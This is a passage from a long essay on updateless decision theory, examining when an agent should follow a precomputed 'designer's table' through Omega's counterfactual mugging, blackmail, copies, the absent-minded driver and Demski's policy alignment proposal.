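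This is the closest thing in engineering to the designer's table. Someone outside the machine chooses every entry before the machine starts, by averaging over what might happen. But the control designer begins with a known cost function and an accurate model of the system. Anyone relying on the second premise has to explain how the imagined designer would arrive at anything comparable.

### When no table is best

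If an agent has finitely many observations, actions and steps, and doesn't randomise, it has finitely many possible tables, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Allowing random actions makes the number of tables infinite, but Sinha and Mahajan note that randomising gains nothing for an agent that remembers everything. Its random behaviour is equivalent to picking one of the ordinary tables at random at the start, and the average result across those tables can't be better than the result of the best one.

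If the agent might run forever, there may be no best table. Suppose it can act only once, and the reward is 1 − 1/n for acting at step n and 0 for never acting. The reward is then 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. For any table that has the agent act at some step, another table gets a higher reward by having it act one step later. An agent that compares acting now with acting at the next step will therefore always wait, and will never act.

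A gambling game has the same structure. A player starts with $1 and bets everything on each roll of a die, doubling the money on any number except 1 and losing it all on a 1. A plan to stop after n rolls has an expected value of (2 × 5/6)^n = (5/3)^n dollars, which is about $165 for ten rolls, so planning one more roll always seems better. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

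Sinha and Mahajan remark that, when a problem goes on forever, it isn't immediately obvious that an optimal policy exists, even if the rewards are bounded. In their setting one does, because there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and each step's reward counts for less than the last by a constant factor γ. If rewards lie between 0 and R, two tables that agree for the first N steps can differ in expected utility by at most

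γ^N R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, tables that agree for 100 steps differ by less than 0.0003.

More generally, a best table exists if the agent has finitely many observations and actions at each step, expected utilities have an upper limit, and the effect of later entries shrinks toward zero. To see why, let S be the lowest number that no table's expected utility exceeds. The designer fills in the rows, shortest histories first, giving each an action that still allows the rest of the table to bring the total arbitrarily close to S. At least one action always qualifies because there are finitely many. For any number of steps, the finished table agrees with tables whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close to S. Since later entries hardly matter, its own expected utility must be S. In the waiting problem, following this procedure puts "wait" in every row, which gives a utility of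 0. The procedure fails there because, however long two tables have agreed, one may still go on to get nearly 1 while the other gets 0.

A designer who cares about the distant future as much as the near future can't assume that later entries matter less and less. They could settle for a nearly optimal table by choosing a margin and accepting any table within it. With a margin of 0.01, acting at step 100 or any later step is good enough, so "what the designer would have written" no longer describes a single table. The agent also has to keep to whichever table the designer chooses, even though it could gain about 0.0001 at step 100 by waiting one more step.

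## When the best table has a row the agent would rather not follow

An agent that keeps to a nearly optimal table can lose something like 0.0001 of utility by doing so. It can lose much more when predictors are involved. A predictor can reward an agent for what it would do in a row it doesn't reach, so the best table can include that row even though following it is a plain loss for an agent that does reach it. The third premise is that the agent should follow the row anyway.

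### Paying on tails

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. You learn about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

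The only row that matters is the one for "tails, and Omega asks for $100". A table with "pay" in that row is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a table with "refuse" is worth nothing, so the best table has "pay". But an agent that reaches the row knows that the coin landed tails. From there, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Filling in the table one row at a time therefore gives the wrong entry, because what happens after heads depends on the entry for tails.

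Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its forecasts are right with probability a, whatever the agent's entry, then "pay" is worth 5,000a − 50 dollars and "refuse" is worth 5,000(1 − a). Paying is better whenever a is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

The prior matters more. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined an opposite character, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Say the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. "Pay" is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and "refuse" is worth 10,000p, so "pay" belongs in the best table only if p is below about 0.33. Meeting Omega doesn't remove No-mega from the calculation. No-mega rewards the entry in cases where the agent never meets Omega, and an updateless agent goes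 on counting those cases at their original probability. If the designer gave No-mega too much weight, the agent will refuse Omega however much it has since learned about who is really out there. (The coin here is a matter of chance. If Omega used a fact of mathematics instead, it would also matter whether the designer should have worked it out before writing.)

### From picking an action to picking a table

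Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now usually called UDT1 or UDT 1.0, already pays Omega. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally. The agent has a list of programs, each of which might be the world or part of it. Let E be one way that all these programs could run from start to finish, and U(E) the utility of their running that way. When the agent receives an input X, it scores every possible output Y by

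EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E),

and returns the output with the highest score. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run in way E if the agent returns Y on input X. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left open how it would work.

The input only identifies the row the agent is filling in and doesn't change the probabilities of heads and tails. On tails, the agent still counts the run in which the coin lands heads, so it gives "pay" a score of 4,950.

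Dai himself found a problem on which UDT1 fails. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, they get $20 between them, and otherwise nothing. There are four possible tables.

| Entry for "you are copy 1" | Entry for "you are copy 2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
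| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Copy 1 asks what would follow if the input "1" led to A. The answer depends on the output for "2", which copy 1 isn't choosing. Nothing favours one letter over the other, and if both copies break the tie in the same way, they choose the same letter and get nothing. Copy 1 would do better if its mathematical intuition happened to include the fact that copy 2 will choose B. But then the coordination would come from the intuition, and UDT1 doesn't guarantee that.

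This case forced the correction. In UDT1.1, the agent scores whole input-output mappings. If f is such a mapping, McAllister's formula is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs run in way E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest score and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). Both copies do the same calculation. As long as they have the same rule for breaking ties, both arrive at, say, "1 gives A, 2 gives B", and each looks up its own entry. McAllister notes that the search for f* doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the result only has to do it once. A mapping of this kind is a table, and UDT1.1 is the policy selection that Soares and Fallenstein prefer.

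*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a case where the failure occurs without a tie. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and has it choose again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. The only best table has green in both rows. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks that its other choice will be green with probability q. It values green at 10q and red at 5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below one third. If it does this on both tries, it earns $5 instead of $10. If the experimenter didn't say which try it was, the agent would have a single row to fill in and would press green both times.

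### Rows that need probabilities

Choosing the whole table is not enough in every problem, because sometimes the best entry isn't an action at all. Consider the absent-minded driver. On the way home, he passes two intersections that look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He has only one row for both intersections. If he continues with probability p, the trip is worth

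p × [4(1 − p) + p] = 4p − 3p².

Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. The best entry is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Randomising gains nothing for an agent that remembers everything, at least in the control problems that Sinha and Mahajan consider. The driver gains from it because he forgets. In another toy problem, the Surprise Game, the agent's memory is fine and the gain comes from a predictor. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It wins 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent's row assigns to fighting. The expected utility is

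0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = −p² + 0.5p + 0.5.

The agent's expected payoff is 0.5 if it never fights and 0 if it always does. The maximum is 9/16, when it fights with probability p = 1/4. Mixing the two pure tables doesn't just average their results, because the monster's preparations depend on the probability in the row and not on what the agent turns out to do.

Both problems have one row, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree about them. Either version can handle them if its possible outputs include probabilities.

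The Surprise Game also tests the third premise. With p = 1/4, the monster is unprepared three times out of four. An agent that treats the monster's state as already settled will value fighting at 0.75 and the safe reward at 0.5, so it will want to fight for certain. If its row had it always fight, the monster would always be prepared. An agent that reasons this way is indifferent only when p = 1/2, and then it averages 0.5, no better than never fighting.

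Whether the row looks bad to the driver depends on how he calculates. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he might put the chance of being at the first at 3/5. If he considers only what to do now and assumes he will stick to 2/3 at the other intersection, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Leaving is worth 2/5 × 4, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the row.

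But suppose he keeps the 3/5 and looks for a new probability to use from now on. The value is then

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. A driver who acts on this will average 1 per trip instead of 4/3. His mistake is to change p while holding fixed his chance of having reached the second intersection, which depends on p. So this row doesn't ask him to sacrifice anything. It only seems to if he forgets that the same entry governed the earlier intersection.

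### When the agent knows what the row will cost

Omega's request is harder to explain away, because someone who refuses on tails really does keep $100. Threats raise the same difficulty. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an AI researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a stock-trading agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher would also lose $150 million if the virus became active, so he releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. An agent whose row for "the virus is out" is "pay" therefore loses $100 million, while if the row is "refuse", the researcher does not release the virus. But an agent that finds the virus already released can save $50 million by paying.

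In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises a close relative of updateless decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Yudkowsky and Soares would have him refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he replies, meaning that someone who has already received the demand can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

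If the blackmailer were infallible, an agent that refuses would never receive a demand, so the row requiring refusal would never harm it. Schwarz therefore assumes a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but sometimes wrong. He also rules out any later blackmailers whom a refusal might deter. The mugging doesn't require a fallible predictor, since even a perfect Omega asks for the $100 half the time.

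The philosopher William MacAskill turns the objection into a principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each action will yield should take the action that yields the most. On tails, the agent knows that paying will leave it $100 poorer, so the principle requires it to refuse.

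In MacAskill's example, called Bomb, there are two transparent boxes and you must take one. The right box costs $100. You can see a live bomb in the left box, and if you take that box you will burn to death slowly. A predictor put the bomb there if it forecast that you would take the right box if you saw a bomb in the left one, and otherwise left the box empty. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the predictor's failure rate as one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your choices again.

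If the table's row for "bomb on the left" says "take left", the agent will see a bomb and die only if the predictor errs, which happens with probability 10⁻²⁴, whereas if the row says "take right", the agent will almost always see a bomb and pay $100. "Take left" therefore belongs in the best table unless avoiding the death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars ($100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴). MacAskill finds it implausible that someone looking at the bomb should take the left box, whatever they thought beforehand.

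One reply is that the agent can't be sure it is looking at a bomb. To predict what the agent would do, a predictor may have to run something very like the agent, and that copy would also seem to see a bomb. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes a cautious version of this point, that an agent that refuses to pay is in a sense acting as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is part of the blackmailer's prediction. In the comments on his post, Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This seems at least partly right. A predictor might work from the agent's source code without creating anything that has a point of view, and the best table would be the same. So the case for following the row shouldn't depend on the agent being unsure whether it is real.

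A symmetric version of the mugging makes a better reply. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that treats the other outcome as irrelevant refuses in both cases and gets nothing. Each row of the table looks bad when the agent reaches it, but an agent that follows both rows gains $9,900 however the coin lands, so it doesn't have to weigh a real loss against a prize in a world that didn't happen.

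Defenders of row-by-row choice have two answers. The first is that, given what Omega had already forecast, the agent would still have been $100 richer if it had refused on the side where it found itself. This is consistent, but it leaves the agent with nothing when it could have had thousands. The second is that an agent that knows it will do the same on both sides should treat its own payment as a sign that the prize is coming, and so could pay without being updateless. This answer weakens if Omega asks for $200 on one side and $100 on the other, because the agent can no longer assume that the two choices match.

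### Consistency over time

The other main reply is that row-by-row choice conflicts with itself. Before the toss, an agent that knew about the mugging would want to be bound to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for the $100. A row-by-row agent that cared only about money would pay up to $4,950 for such a contract, but after tails it would want to be free of it, even though its values hadn't changed. An updateless agent would not need the contract. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, it is meant to act as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand.

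*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also argues that selecting a whole policy is more flexible than choosing row by row. An agent that selects a policy can always pick the one that responds to each observation as a row-by-row agent would, but a row-by-row agent can't always match the best policy. So whenever the two methods differ, the agent that selects a policy does better, as judged before the observations come in. Schwarz and MacAskill dispute that the agents should be judged from that point.

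Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if the problem is fair. They allow some of an agent's actions to be self-modifications, which force particular entries into other rows. For any policy that uses such actions, they construct an effective policy, which replaces each self-modification with an action that looks identical from outside and writes the forced entries in directly. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron only pretends to, and already behaves as the rewired robot would. A problem is fair if any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair problem, therefore, no self-modifying policy can beat every policy without self-modification.

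They find the theorem unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent makes one enormous choice, so there is no later decision for an earlier one to trust. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it reaches a situation. UDT 1.0 fits that better, but to prove the matching result for it, they have to assume that the agent never falls into traps like the red and green buttons. Specifically, they assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's entries will also look at least as good as the agent's own entry when the agent considers it separately. They acknowledge that this assumes too much of the conclusion.

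The theorem also can't settle the dispute with Schwarz. A UDT 1.1 agent doesn't want to change because it still scores tables by its prior, including the parts it now knows to be false. Schwarz can accept that such an agent is stable and still think it is wrong to pay. He starts from what he calls standard lore in decision theory, that people are sometimes better off being irrational, so it wouldn't surprise him that a rational agent would pay to restrict its own later choices. The consistency argument does show that an agent that chooses row by row does worse by its own standards and can foresee this.

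### What the designer gains from a costly row

A designer doesn't have to decide whether paying is rational. Schwarz separates the question of how to choose from the question of which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it does well over its lifetime. He agrees that the engineer should take into account the blackmail an agent avoids by being known to refuse, but adds that the best rule depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory. That would make the problem unfair. In a fair problem, an engineer who expects good predictors wants "refuse" in the blackmail row, and Schwarz's objection to refusing is no reason for the engineer to write anything else.

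Schwarz would get that entry by changing what the agent cares about and leaving its decision rule alone. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay, and one that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make one that considers only the causal effects of its actions and cares what happens to others.

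A proud agent and an updateless one act the same on the blackmail row, but they can differ elsewhere. The proud agent also fights when nobody has predicted that it would and fighting only does harm, and Schwarz accepts that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. He thinks such cases practically never arise. That may be true for people, but MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect them to be frequent for AI systems, whose code or weights other agents can copy and inspect. Pride also conflicts with the purpose of the designer's table, which is to express what the designer wants. An agent that has acquired pride for tactical reasons wants something that the designer doesn't.

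The mugging is easier to accept from the position of a designer with many agents. If a designer builds a thousand robots, collects all their winnings, and expects Omega to toss a separate coin for each, then with "pay" in the row, about 500 robots hand over $100 and about 500 receive $10,000, for a net gain of roughly $4.95 million. The policy that makes some robots pay also earns the designer real money through the others, so paying can be justified without caring about a world that didn't happen.

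The puzzle returns with a single robot, or with a thousand that share one coin. A designer who sees the coin land tails is about to lose $100 for nothing and would like to change the row. If Omega can foresee that too, the robot was never going to get the $10,000. The designer then has a reason to make the row impossible to change, but the agent had the same reason for wanting a contract. So appealing to the designer's interest doesn't quite replace the argument about consistency, because the appeal works only with the designer's interest at the time of writing. Someone who thinks that later knowledge should override earlier plans can apply that view to designers as well as agents.

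### The causal designer's table

Everything so far assumes that the designer counts the forecast among the results of writing the row. Whether a designer does so depends on the designer's own decision theory, as Dai accepted in 2009. MacDermott and colleagues separate two questions that are easy to run together. One is whether to choose an action given what the agent has observed, or to choose the rule that assigns actions to observations. In their notation, a causal agent that chooses row by row maximises

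E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o],

where D is the decision, o is what the agent has observed, and "do" means that something outside the model sets D to d. An updateless agent maximises

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)],

where D̃ is the decision rule and the observation no longer appears. The other question is what changes when the rule changes. On a physical notion of causation, only things downstream of this particular agent's rule can change. On a logical notion, the outputs of every other copy of the same code change too.

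Answering the first question is enough to settle some puzzles. In a version of Newcomb's Problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the money, will leave the $1,000 in the other. MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even if it considers only what its choices physically cause, because its rule affects the forecast. A designer who writes the table before the forecast is made is in the same position.

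Suppose a designer who counts only physical effects writes a mugging row on Tuesday. The row causes Omega's forecast if Omega makes it on Wednesday by reading the finished table, but it can't affect a forecast Omega made on Monday by studying the designer. Let q be the probability that Monday's forecast was "pay".

| When Omega forecasts | Causal value of writing "pay" | Causal value of writing "refuse" | What the causal designer writes |
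|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, after the writing | $4,950 | $0 | pay |
| Monday, before the writing | $5,000q − $50 | $5,000q | refuse |

If Omega made its forecast on Monday, the causal designer does $50 better by writing "refuse", whatever q is. But if Omega predicts well, it will have foreseen this, so q is close to zero and the designer ends up with almost nothing. A designer who also counts the logical connection between the forecast and the entry writes "pay" for both dates and expects about $4,950 each time. If the agent can find out when Omega made its forecast, the causal designer's table will say "refuse" for Monday and "pay" for the other date, although the coin, the stakes and Omega's accuracy are the same.

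The same thing happens with copies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its duplicate, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A causal designer who rewrites the agent before it is copied changes both players, and so writes "cooperate". After the copying, the same designer can rewrite one player without changing the other, and so writes "defect". If each copy has a designer who reasons this way after the copying, both copies defect and get 1.

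An agent built by a causal designer won't correct the table later either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine that the blackmailing researcher stole the agent's original source code and is now deciding whether to release the virus. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it can't give in. But the researcher is predicting what the original code will do, and the agent regards that prediction as outside its control. If the agent is certain that the virus is coming either way, it expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent that recognised that the researcher's prediction depends on its own decision would accept the rewrite and never receive the threat.

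Dai expected an agent with a causal designer to be content with its own decision rule, to take only the closed box in Newcomb's Problem, and to defect against an AI that someone else had built. For forecasts made after the table was written, the table can contain rows that look bad when the agent reaches them, and under the third premise the agent should follow them anyway. For forecasts made before then, the table already matches what a row-by-row agent would do, so the agent can follow all of those rows without regret but still miss the $10,000.

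## What "the designer would have written" can mean

A causal designer and an updateless one write different tables, but even for a single designer, "would have written" can be read in three ways. Suppose the garden robot's designer thinks her flower bed holds ferns, which need water whenever the soil is dry. In fact it holds cacti, which the water would kill. On the literal reading, the right entry for "dry" is whatever she would actually write if she had unlimited time. That might be "wait", if she used some of the time to look at the plants. On the scoring reading, the right entry is the one that does best by her current probabilities and utilities, which is "water". On the third reading, it is whatever an improved designer would want, and one who knew about the cacti would want "wait".

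Dai used two of these readings in 2009. His first description of the giant lookup table uses the literal reading, and the more precise version he gave Yudkowsky uses a scoring rule. Only the improved-designer reading lets anyone correct the designer from outside.

### Four thousand years of filling in rows

Read literally, the phrase is a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals. The best-known analysis of them comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) covers it at length. On this analysis, "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, when B happens in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true because the most similar worlds where I strike it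 have a dry match and plenty of oxygen. Adding "in a room without oxygen" after "match" makes the claim false, because the relevant worlds are now ones where the match has no oxygen to burn.

This works well enough for a designer who needs one more free afternoon to fill in six rows. But if the robot works for 30 mornings, its table has about 2.1 billion rows, and filling in one row a minute without sleep would take her almost 4,100 years. The table could be finished in a world where she ages very slowly, thinks a billion times faster, or hands the work down to successors. None of these worlds is obviously the nearest to ours, and each might produce a different table.

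Lewis allows several worlds to tie for nearest. If the designer writes "water" in some of them and "wait" in others, then it is false that she would have written "water" and false that she would have written "wait". Stalnaker allows at most one nearest world, a constraint called "uniqueness" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*. One of the two claims must then be true, but if nothing settles which world is nearest, it is indeterminate which one.

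A logically impossible condition would be worse, because no possible world satisfies it. On Lewis's analysis, every counterfactual that starts from it is true by default, so it would be true that she would have written "water" and also true that she would have written "wait". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for a simpler analysis, on which, if President Kennedy couldn't have passed universal healthcare, it is true that he would have covered insects if he had passed it. Unlimited time is probably not logically impossible, but a finite brain that keeps an endless table in mind may be. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to avoid this result, but they still have to decide which impossible world is nearest.

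Lewis thought that context, including the speaker's purposes, limits which worlds count. So anyone using the definition can stipulate that the designer ages slowly and otherwise stays the same. That narrows the answers but makes part of the table depend on whoever chose the stipulation. It may also be hard to keep everything else the same. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone is making sure that no fire starts and would strike a match only if it were wet, so it is false that the match would have lit if struck. Similarly, if the designer would spend four thousand years on a watering table only if she had lost interest in everything else, the version of her who would write it is a poor guide to what the actual designer wants.

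### Drift and the order of the rows

Even a patient designer could change her values in that time. Half of the 2.1 billion rows belong to the thirtieth morning. If she starts with the shortest histories and stops caring about plants halfway through, the robot will tend the garden for 29 mornings and neglect it on the last. If she starts with the longest, it will neglect the garden until the last morning. She wouldn't have endorsed either table at any point.

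The order can matter even if her values stay fixed, because the best entry in an early row depends on what the agent will do later. A designer who fills in the first morning's rows first therefore has to guess what she will write for the last morning, more than two thousand years later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In its driving example, a labeller compares two paths, of which Path 1 is quicker. If preferring Path 1 would produce an agent that later drives off a cliff, the labeller should prefer Path 2.

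Unlimited time presumably includes time to revise. But she might revise in circles, or settle on a table that depends on where she started.

Another option is to copy the designer and have each copy fill in one row on the same afternoon. The copies then have no time to drift, and no row is written before the others. But each copy has to guess what the others will write, as in the red and green button problem. A copy could avoid this by working out the whole table before writing her single entry, but for the 30-morning garden that would again take four thousand years.

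### When the extra time changes the answer

There is a more general problem with defining something by what would happen under special conditions. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, found it in the work of several philosophers of knowledge and in John Rawls's definition of "good". Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives the general form of the definitions at risk:

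X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G if X were in circumstances C.

Such a definition can fail because putting X in circumstances C may change whether X is F. Suppose a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. A chameleon sitting unobserved on a leaf is green, but it turns red whenever anyone looks at it. The definition counts it as red even while it is green. Or suppose an act is good if a fully rational version of the agent would want to do it. By this definition, a squash player who loses a match should shake hands with his opponent, because a rational version of him would do so calmly, even though the actual player would lose his temper and hit her.

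Giving a designer unlimited time can change what she would write. Suppose she builds a robot to answer her letters because she is too busy to do it herself. With unlimited time she wouldn't be busy, so she might write "leave it for me" in every row. The blog post *Dispositions and Counterfactual* (2006) gives a shorter example, in which my idealised self would believe "I am ideal", but that doesn't mean I ought to believe it.

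The philosopher Michael Smith repairs this by treating the ideal version as an adviser. On his view, the hot-tempered squash player should do what the rational one would want him to do, which is to skip the handshake. This repair suits the designer's table, since its writer is already giving instructions for use somewhere else. She can write the letter robot's rows for the busy woman who will use it. But she has to care about that woman's wishes, and after four thousand years she may feel that the two of them have little in common.

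Making the special conditions less extreme can also help. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses Kate Manne's view that you have a reason to do something only if an ideal adviser could talk you into being motivated to do it. Suppose a man is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but after a full conversation with the adviser he would already know, so he wouldn't be motivated to find out. Manne instead considers a shorter conversation, in which the adviser only mentions that the drink isn't what he thinks.

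Hyun accepts this answer for the man with the petrol, but adds the case of a lonely woman who finds all company exhausting. She has a reason to call an old friend, but even the shortest talk with an adviser would leave her wanting no more company. Giving the designer only a little extra time has the same problem if a single free evening would make the designer want to answer her own letters.

### Scoring tables by what the designer believes now

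The scoring reading avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to write anything. Abram Demski proposes a version of it in *Policy Alignment*, a forum post. He imagines a robot helping a perfectly rational human, who has probabilities P_H and utilities U_H. Let e be the robot's state of knowledge, which here plays the part of a history, and let R(e) be the action it takes in that state. What the human would like the robot to do is

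R(e) = the action a that maximises Σ_s P_H(s | R(e) = a) U_H(s),

where s ranges over complete ways the world could be. For each possible action, the human asks how things would probably go if the robot were such as to take that action in state e, and averages the utilities. Demski calls any attempt to approximate this policy alignment.

The formula conditions on the robot's response to e, not on e itself, so the human evaluates the row without first learning what the robot has learned. It has the same form as the UDT1 formula, with the human's probabilities in place of the agent's. Demski mostly ignores the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1, but conditioning on a whole table instead of a single response gives a rule for choosing tables.

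He contrasts this with value learning, in which a robot learns the human's utilities and maximises them using its own probabilities. Value learning has to separate what people believe from what they want, and their choices may not provide enough information to do so. Suppose a flower bed holds either orchids, which watering would drown, or ferns, which watering would save. One designer thinks there is a 10% chance of orchids and counts losing them as 9 times as bad as saving ferns is good. Another thinks there is a 50% chance and counts the loss and the gain as equal. For both, the expected loss from watering equals the expected gain, at 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1 for the first designer and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 1 for the second. If they interpret evidence in the same way, they will agree about every row of the table, because new evidence changes the ratio of expected loss to expected gain by the same factor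 for both.

Suppose a value-learning robot uses its own estimate instead, a 20% chance of orchids. It waits for the first designer, because the expected loss from watering is 1.8 and the expected gain is 0.8, but waters for the second, because the expected loss is only 0.2 against the same gain. The robot therefore does opposite things for two designers who would have written identical tables. Demski's rule treats them alike because it uses only the combination of probability and utility, which already determines their choices.

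The robot's own beliefs may be better than the designer's. A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner, unaware that it knows them, would rather it didn't. Demski answered that this depends on whether the owner trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If she does, she will favour a policy of buying when the AI is confident, and it will buy. If she has good reason to think its confidence is misplaced, she won't want it to buy. Demski also gives a harder case, in which the AI expects a plan to do a great deal of good, the humans expect it to do great harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner would carry out the plan, but a policy-aligned robot would not.

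Giving the robot a prior that nobody holds could also go badly. Demski considers the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable worlds and favours those with short descriptions. It might give some strange world more weight than ours. That world's inhabitants could offer to promote human values there if the AI promoted theirs here, and an updateless AI with that prior might accept. With the designer's prior, the AI would accept only if the designer approved of the deal.

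### One mistake in every row

The drawback of the scoring reading is that the designer's errors carry over into every row. Suppose she is certain that the soil sensor works, but its wires are crossed, so that it reports "dry" when the soil is wet. In the table that she ranks highest, the action for "dry" is still to water. She expects this table to earn 1 over two mornings, but it actually earns −1. No row corrects for the crossed wires, because she is certain that the sensor works and so gives a correction no value.

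A small initial doubt about the wiring would be enough to correct the later rows. Suppose the sensor has a warning light that she thinks is four times as likely to flash on any morning if the wires are crossed. Watering on a "dry" reading is worth 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of crossed wires, so the entry should change once p passes one half. If she starts with p at one in a thousand, five flashes in a row multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which is just enough to pass one half. If she starts at one in a million, it takes ten flashes. No number of flashes is enough if she starts at zero, or if she wrongly believes that the flashes are unrelated to the wiring.

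This supports Demski's main reply to the complaint that human beliefs are poor. A policy chosen by a fixed prior mostly acts as if it had learned from its observations, and people who trust an algorithm more than themselves can favour rows that follow the algorithm. The reply is good when the designer is unsure about roughly the right things, but Demski concedes that people can easily be wrong about which algorithms to trust.

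In a comment that begins *What about calling it "policy alignment" in analogy with "value alignment"?*, Dai wrote that he was too confused about what his prior should be to want an AI to use it uncritically. He thought the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct probabilities if they measure how real each possible world is, but that perhaps it should use his if they measure how much he cares about each world. Demski replied that he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely".

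Mistaken beliefs also cause problems for people who try to give an agent only their values. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (2024) describes cases in which no reward function (a rule that scores what an agent does) would make the agent behave as the user expects, because the user is wrong about the agent. The scoring reading still gives an answer in these cases, since it can rank tables using mistaken beliefs, but the best table may disappoint the designer.

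### Four hard rows

**The designer never existed.** The robot may find records showing that nobody matching her description ever lived. If the literal reading means asking what she would have written in the world those records describe, it supposes that she exists there, so the row is no longer about a world without her. Brogaard and Salerno's *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* examines a similar argument about truth by Alvin Plantinga. Suppose that a statement is true only if ideally placed believers would believe it. Then "There are no ideally placed believers" could never be true, since anyone in a position to judge it would reject it. Ideal conditions would therefore have to hold in every possible world. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* analyses the assumptions behind such arguments, including one concluding that a rational enquirer necessarily exists.

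The remedy is to have the writer consider the row from the actual world, as she already does on the scoring reading. She is sure that she exists, so she will choose an entry to suit worlds where the records are forged or the robot's memory is faulty, probably "carry on, and check the records". A robot that really had come about without her would then treat good evidence of this as a forgery. If she assigns zero probability to the robot seeing such records, and no predictor's behaviour depends on the row, every entry scores the same.

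**The designer has since said the opposite.** On the ninth morning the soil reads dry, and the designer, standing in the garden, shouts, "Don't water!" Under the literal reading, the decision depends on what an imaginary version of her would have written after thousands of years of reflection, rather than on what she is saying now.

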